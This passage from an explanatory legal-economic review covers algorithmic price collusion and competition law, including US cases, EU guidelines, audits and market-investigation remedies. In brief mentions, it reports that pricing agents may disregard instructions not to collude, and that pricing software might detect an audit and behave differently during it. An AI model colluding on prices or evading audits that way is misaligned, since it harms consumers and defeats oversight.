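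Harrington is hopeful that a good definition exists, because the legitimate benefits of pricing software, such as estimating demand and adjusting quickly to changes in cost, do not require a firm to influence its rivals' future prices. He does not have the definition yet, but he proposes to let algorithms learn in simulated markets, look for properties that appear only when prices end up high, then ban those properties and run the simulations again. For a legal basis he suggests Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, as Ezrachi and Stucke had.

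Gal (2019), in *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements*, tries to bring more algorithmic coordination under the existing concept of agreement. American courts accept certain practices as plus factors if they make coordination easier, could have been avoided by the firm and have no adequate competitive justification. Gal argues that using an algorithm can be such a practice. Even when the algorithm learns by itself, people choose its goal and the examples it learns from, and they can restrict what it may do. If competitors can read the algorithm, they can also see in advance how the firm will respond to a price cut, which Gal regards as communication.

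Gal agrees that the "Bob" test works for easy cases like the poster cartel but rejects Ohlhausen's view that existing law is enough. She suggests reconsidering Harvard law professor Donald Turner's proposal to make practices that facilitate coordination unlawful in themselves, rather than using them as evidence of an agreement. But she would not condemn software that only does what people were already doing lawfully and makes coordination no easier.

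Her argument about communication does not apply to Klein's case, because his algorithms could not read each other. A claimant would have to rely on the firm's decision to use a learning program without restrictions. The firm would reply that it wanted to price more efficiently, and that may well be true. Harrington's prohibition would avoid this argument about motives, but nobody can currently tell a firm which algorithms it would cover.

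Some scholars think no new law is needed. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that American antitrust law already reaches tacit collusion by algorithms, because the assumptions that justify tolerating it between people do not apply to software. Harrington draws a similar contrast but thinks courts would still require evidence of communication.

### Oxera's more reassuring view

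The gap's importance depends on how often cases fall within it. Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business*, published in November 2020, offered some reassurance. It is the source of the prediction about artificial intelligence that Fish and colleagues quoted. The article is unsigned, so its argument is best attributed to the consultancy, not to Klein.

Oxera observed that the forms of collusion that are hardest to prosecute are also the hardest to achieve. Software makes explicit cartels easy to run, but existing law covers them. Hub-and-spoke collusion is harder to prove, because an authority has to show that the competing clients were aware of the likely effect of handing over their pricing. An authority may have no case against tacit or autonomous collusion, but firms or their algorithms would have to reach a stable high price without an agreement, while costs and demand change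 and new competitors arrive. Authorities could therefore take some comfort, since they could either prosecute a form of collusion or expect it to be rare.

Oxera illustrated this with a diagram not based on measurements, and warned that the reassurance might not last, because technology would make the more difficult forms feasible. The warning has held up, because language models can keep prices high without the long learning that Klein's programs needed. Some obstacles remain, but the reassurance is weaker than it was in 2020, and it was never an argument that the law had no gap.

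### European law since 2020

The European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines of 2023, which explain how it applies Article 101 to dealings between competitors, adopt Vestager's position. They compare an algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a firm's direction. A firm that takes part in an illegal pricing practice cannot defend itself by saying that software set the price. This settles who is responsible for an illegal practice, but not whether it is illegal for algorithms to learn to keep prices high without any contact.

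Inderst and Thomas (2025), in *Algorithms and Antitrust*, argue that algorithms challenge the established principles for deciding what counts as a cartel. They propose asking how consumers would be affected if an authority blocked a particular function of the algorithm. For example, if petrol stations' software could no longer respond instantly to a rival's price cut, prices might fall because undercutting would become profitable again, or rise because competition would slow down. This test addresses the harm more directly than searching for messages does, but it requires predicting how a hypothetical market would behave.

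Inderst and Thomas also report that Germany and Italy have enacted provisions that can address algorithmic collusion outside the cartel prohibition. These provisions cover other problems too, but they suggest that legislators did not want to rely on the prohibition alone. Practising lawyers seem to agree with Klein about the prohibition's limits. In *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (March 2026), the law firm Goodwin told clients that Article 101 "finds no purchase" when systems arrive at high prices independently.

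The Commission came closest to stretching the concept of a concerted practice in 2016, when it objected to container shipping companies announcing price increases three to five weeks ahead. It feared that the announcements let the companies test each other's intentions. The companies offered commitments, so no court ruled on the theory. Even if a court accepted it, it would probably not cover Klein's algorithms, because they charged their prices without announcing them in advance.

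### American cases on shared software

Most of the American litigation concerns competitors that use the same pricing software, which is a different problem from Klein's. When competitors share a supplier, a court can examine evidence such as contracts, data flows and what the clients knew about each other. According to Goodwin, using the same algorithm is not enough for liability under Section 1. Courts are more receptive to a claim if the software uses competitors' current private data to set prices, or steers its users towards the same price. They are less receptive if clients can ignore the recommendations and the supplier keeps their confidential data separate.

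*Gibson v. Cendyn* fell on the lawful side of that line. Hotel guests had sued several Las Vegas hotel operators that licensed pricing software from the same company. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. The hotels remained free to set their own prices, so the court held that their separate licences did not restrain trade, even if prices rose once they all used the software. The guests had already dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other, so the court did not have to decide what would prove such a conspiracy.

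The claims against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, went further because they involved private data. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the renters' main claims proceed. The renters alleged that each landlord gave RealPage its confidential data knowing that competing landlords did the same and that RealPage would use all of it to recommend rents. The case ended without a verdict. In *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, Strupp (2026) reported in November that a federal court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million.

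RealPage also settled with the US Department of Justice in 2025. A group of states says the settlement does not resolve their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia has a separate case, but a judge has cancelled the trial planned for March 2027, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports. The settlements show that sharing data through a supplier can be expensive, but they do not establish that it is illegal, and they do not bear on firms that share neither data nor a supplier.

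California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes shared software easier to challenge. It covers a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The statute prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. Claimants also no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action when they file a lawsuit.

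Two firms that each build their own learning algorithm fall outside that definition. Two sellers that subscribe to the same language model and give it each other's public prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm as the statute defines it. But a claimant would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion, and the experiments with language models involved neither.

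## Audits, limits on algorithms and market investigations, from 2020 to 2026

In the November 2020 version of his simulation paper, Klein rejected a ban on pricing by algorithm as "sure to be excessive". A legislator could consider such a ban if competition law does not reach software that learns to keep prices high. In his July 2020 essay, Klein had also opposed rules for all sectors at once. Pricing software makes it cheaper to change prices, helps firms manage their stock and brings supply and demand into line faster, and a general rule would put those benefits at risk.

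Klein also had narrower measures in mind. An authority could limit what an algorithm sees or when it acts, change the design of the market, audit the software, or investigate a whole market without suspecting anyone of an infringement. He sketched these ideas in a few pages and left the details to others. In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, he still announces a discussion of policy but changes one legal phrase. He writes that algorithms may collude without the "coordination" needed for an infringement, replacing the earlier "communication or agreement". The earlier wording is clearer, because tacit collusion is also a kind of coordination.

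### Setting prices at the same moment

Klein's most specific idea was to make firms update their prices at the same time and stop their algorithms from responding to past prices. In his simulation the firms took turns, so each algorithm could base its price on its rival's. Under the new rule it would have no rival price to respond to, so its table would shrink from 49 entries to seven, one for each price it can charge, and it could not punish a price cut.

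The long-run value of charging a price p then becomes

V(p) = π(p, s) + δW,

where s is the price the rival sets at the same moment and W is the value of all later periods. In the original simulation, a firm's price affected the rival's next price and therefore its own later profit. Here W is the same whatever the firm charges, so it should simply maximise its profit now. If both firms charge 1/2, either can gain by cutting its price to 1/3, and at 1/3 by cutting it to 1/6. The undercutting stops there, because a further cut would leave the firm with nothing.

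The rule needs both the requirement to set prices simultaneously and the ban on memory. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms set their prices simultaneously and still colluded, because they remembered the previous period. The ban on memory would be much harder to enforce than the timing, since a firm needs its old prices and sales to estimate demand. A regulator would have to let the software learn from past prices while forbidding it to react to them. An inspector can tell learning from reacting in a Q-learning table, but the two are hard to separate in a language model that reads the sales history as text before it sets a price.

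The rule also would not guarantee low prices. Klein mentions a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning algorithms without memory still earned supra-competitive profits. He suspects this was not real collusion, since the algorithms had no means of retaliating, but their customers would have overpaid anyway.

Klein also asked whether such a rule would reduce efficiency too much. For example, a baker who may change prices only at nine in the morning cannot mark down unsold bread at five in the afternoon.

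Gal has proposed another rule about timing, described in the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023). A regulator would freeze the cheapest seller's price for a period so that the others could undercut it without an immediate response. In the petrol station example, freezing the rival's price for two weeks would double the gain from undercutting to €16,000. A price war could still deter the cut, but it would have to last three weeks instead of two.

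### Hiding rivals' prices

Barring algorithms from using competitors' prices would also end collusion in Klein's market, because firms could not punish price cuts they could not see. But he warned that this result might hold only for algorithms that plan ahead. The same rule can raise prices when algorithms maximise only current profit.

Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units a day, where p is its own price in euros and r is the other shop's price. If they compete, both charge €4. A shop that raises its price by €1 while the other's stays the same loses two sales. Now suppose each shop's software takes no account of the other shop, and both programs happen to try high prices on the same days and low prices on the same days. Each program then records sales of 12 − p, so a €1 increase seems to lose only one sale. Both programs therefore calculate that the best price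 is €6, which is what a single owner of the two shops would charge, without any threats or information about each other's prices.

Klein cites work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt on the underlying mistake, and simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which the programs' experiments became synchronized on their own. This happened only when demand was fairly predictable. Small changes to the profit function had eliminated a similar effect in an older model, and Klein thought the newer result might be equally fragile.

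An authority would therefore have to know what kind of software a firm uses before deciding what information to hide from the software. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt concluded in 2019 that theory gave only limited practical guidance on which kinds of algorithm are more prone to tacit collusion.

### Changing the market around the software

Klein also pointed to measures that do not restrict the algorithms themselves. An online marketplace can rank cheaper sellers higher, as Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest had proposed, so that a price cut wins more customers. This would add little in Klein's simulated market, where the algorithms colluded even though the cheapest seller won every customer. It looks more useful where shoppers tend to overlook the cheapest offer. It also requires the marketplace's cooperation, and a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale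 has no obvious reason to want the lowest prices.

Abada and Lambin, who ran similar simulations of energy markets, proposed two further ideas. One was to split pricing decisions among more decision-makers. Keppo and colleagues' experiments with language models give this some support, since prices fell sharply when a fourth and fifth agent joined the market. The other was to add an algorithm that aims to benefit consumers or society as a whole. Gal's version, according to the OECD, is a "disruptive algorithm", which a regulator would pay one supplier to run at low prices. The regulator would have to find the money, and it would come close to setting prices itself because it would decide how low they should be.

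Gal's least intrusive suggestion, which needs no regulator, is that software acting for consumers could combine their purchases into large orders. A seller would then have much more to gain from undercutting the coordinated price.

### What an audit can find

Klein was interested in audits because he saw that programmers have to specify an algorithm far more exactly than anyone specifies how a manager should decide, and that outsiders can probe that specification. He thought this would help against discrimination by algorithms as well as collusion, but called turning the principle into practical policy a "big challenge".

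The OECD surveyed techniques for auditing algorithms in 2023. Without access to the software, an authority can automatically collect prices from websites or create fake customer accounts to see what different people are offered. These methods show what a firm charges but not why. With access, the authority can read the code, which may reveal the goal the firm has set, such as maximising its own profit or the joint profit of several firms. To find out what a learning algorithm has learned, the authority also has to run the program, as Harrington had proposed.

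Running a pricing algorithm reveals only how it responds to the situations the authority tries. Klein's baseline algorithm could face just seven situations, one for each price its rival might charge. An algorithm that tracks five competitors, each with 100 possible prices, could face ten billion. A firm could also cheat by using pricing software that detects a test and behaves differently during it, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did to pass emissions tests.

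Authorities have investigated complex algorithms successfully. The OECD's main example is an Australian consumer protection case against Trivago, a hotel comparison site that advertised its ability to find the best price. Data scientists at the Australian authority read the code line by line. Each side hired an expert. The experts disagreed about which inputs mattered most in the ranking, but agreed that in about 66% of listings the most prominent offer was not the cheapest. Trivago had to pay A$44.7 million.

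That case depended on a simple question about one company's software, whereas collusion involves at least two companies, and nobody can observe the price that competition would have produced. The OECD therefore considered audits better suited to misconduct by a single firm. It wrote that examining an algorithm alone may not reveal collusion unless someone has programmed it to collude. Staffing has become less of an obstacle. In 2022, 19 of 32 competition authorities surveyed had a data unit, up from 11 of 35 at the end of 2019.

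### Klein's two answers in 2020

In *Prijsalgoritmes, machine learning en mededinging* (2020), Klein and two economists at the Dutch competition authority, the Autoriteit Consument & Markt (ACM), Rob van der Noll and Jan Sviták, argued that it did not seem workable to test algorithms in a simulation or to ban particular techniques, because the outcome depends heavily on competitors' strategies. An algorithm cannot collude unless its rivals follow a strategy that complements its own. They cited German petrol stations, where a single station adopting an algorithm was not enough to draw its competitors into higher prices.

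The objection is a good one, because the result of a test depends largely on which opponent the tester chooses. For example, an algorithm might charge 1/2 as long as its rival does and punish any price cut. It will look fiercely competitive when tested against a program that always charges 1/6, but collusive when tested against a copy of itself.

Yet Klein proposed such tests in a working paper from the same year, and he did not discuss the conflict in either text. One way to reconcile the two, which is an interpretation and not Klein's own argument, is for an authority to copy the software that all the main sellers are using at the same moment and run the copies against each other. The authority would then know the rivals' strategies. Klein tested algorithms together in this way when he applied his forced-deviation test to pairs that had learned in the same market.

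This answers the Dutch article's objection in principle, but an authority would face difficulties that Klein did not have in his simulation. He wrote the demand function himself, so he could calculate whether a price cut was profitable. An authority would have to estimate demand, and a mistake could make an innocent response look like punishment, or the reverse. Klein's algorithms had also almost finished learning. Commercial software may keep learning after the authority copies it, in which case the result would describe a strategy the firm no longer uses. Even a correct result could be disputed, because den Boer and colleagues showed that an algorithm can keep prices high without genuine collusion.

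Regulators also cannot approve each product before its release if they have to inspect competing firms' software together, since some of that software may not exist yet. In *Some Reflections on Algorithms, Tacit Collusion, and the Regulatory Framework*, published in the same issue of the CPI Antitrust Chronicle as Klein's essay, the French officials Moore, Pfister and Piffaut (2020) considered how regulation and competition enforcement might complement each other. They wanted to reduce the risk of collusion while preserving firms' incentives to adopt efficient software. A compulsory test before release would serve that aim badly if it could not distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones.

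Joint inspection requires the power to demand code from every important seller in a market, including those that have done nothing suspicious. This points back to the solution Klein and colleagues preferred, which was to let authorities impose remedies once they have established that competition is restricted. Authorities would use research on algorithmic collusion to support their suspicions and to disable the collusive mechanism in the software. Audits would be a good way to gather evidence in such an investigation.

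### Firms auditing themselves

Authorities now recommend a different kind of audit. In March 2026, the CMA's *AI and collusion* listed Klein's simulation among the studies that support concern about algorithmic collusion. It advised firms that they may need to audit the data and statistical methods behind their prices, whether the software is their own or a supplier's. The CMA thought a traditional audit might not be enough for language models, and suggested testing how the model responds to differently worded instructions and adding explicit instructions not to collude.

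The first suggestion fits the experiments of Fish and colleagues, in which small changes in wording moved prices considerably. But a firm that tests its own software cannot run it against its competitors' algorithms, because it does not have them and can hardly ask for them. The CMA tells firms to take "extreme care" when discussing pricing algorithms with rivals.

Instructions not to collude may not be reliable either. In *Agentic AI*, an April 2026 article for the law firm Linklaters, Prompers, Ford and colleagues warned that AI agents may give such instructions less weight than the goal of making a profit. As an example, they cite a thread on a social network for AI agents in which the agents argued for forming cartels, but this is weak evidence of how they would set prices. The lawyers expect enforcers to ask whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its software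 did.

The OECD has moved in the same direction. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, left liability and AI agents for future research. But in the note the OECD suggests that authorities may need to assess how firms design and supervise their software, and not rely only on evidence of explicit intent. This would make it harder for a firm to plead ignorance. It would not by itself close the gap Klein described, for the same reason that Vestager's principle does not.

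Officials have so far studied algorithmic pricing more than they have taken enforcement action. In September 2025, Comte, Crofts and Bertuzzi reported in *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says* (2025) that Emanuele Tarantino of the European Commission had called for "serious reflections" on AI agents that collude on their own initiative. The next month, the OECD published a survey of the G7 countries, which found that authorities shared similar concerns but had taken only limited enforcement action, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Report on algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025). A later OECD paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), covers how to define AI agents and how widely they are used.

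### Remedies without an infringement

In July 2020 Klein wanted market studies mainly to find out which algorithms firms use and why, and whether prices are collusive even without an agreement. The studies might also show that some practices are good for competition. In the Dutch article, Klein and colleagues went further and asked for authorities to have the power to act on the findings. They named the United Kingdom, Iceland and Mexico as countries where authorities already had such a power, and noted that it also works against tacit collusion between people.

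The British version avoids the legal question that recurs throughout the debate. The CMA says it may be able to use a market investigation to remedy problems caused by coordination without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding, or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit. It was discussing software that reacts predictably to market events, but the reasoning applies equally to software that has learned to collude.

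The CMA would still have to show that competition is not working, and then find a remedy that improves it. It would face Breyer's question, but with more possible answers than a judge has in a cartel case. An authority could consider delaying the software's responses to rivals, changing how offers are ranked or limiting the data the software uses. Each of these can backfire, as the two shops showed, so the authority would need to understand the particular market first. That is a good reason to choose remedies after an investigation rather than write them into a general law.

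The European Commission came close to seeking such a power in June 2020, when it consulted on a "new competition tool" for examining entire markets. It named tacit collusion through algorithms as one possible use, and both Klein and his Dutch co-authors welcomed the plan. The Commission did not go through with it. The Digital Markets Act, which it proposed that December, provides for market investigations only in connection with the largest online platforms. The general version was still only an idea in March 2026, when Martijn Snoep, speaking for the ACM, included its introduction among four topics for a working group of the European Parliament (Snoep, 2026, *Bijdrage Martijn Snoep aan werkgroep Europees Parlement over Europees mededingingsbeleid*).

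Since 2023, national laws have allowed the German and Italian authorities to impose remedies after a sector inquiry without proving an infringement. Inderst and Thomas have begun to work out possible remedies against pricing algorithms under these laws. Their test of how a remedy would affect consumers could also be used to assess Klein's proposed limits on inputs and timing.

In October 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs told parliament in a letter that existing law does not always allow the ACM to intervene. The minister saw value in letting the ACM impose targeted remedies after a market investigation, provided the power was well designed (Eerste Kamer, 2025). In February 2026, a second letter, *Marktwerking, deregulering en wetgevingskwaliteit* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2026), compared different forms of the power but made no policy choices because the government was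 a caretaker at the time.

The next coalition promised to give the ACM the new power. At a committee debate on 19 March, which the Tweede Kamer published under the same title (2026), one member asked whether the ACM could use it against rapid increases in energy prices. Another, Prickaertz, complained that the power's design was still unclear and asked the minister when parliament could expect a finished proposal.
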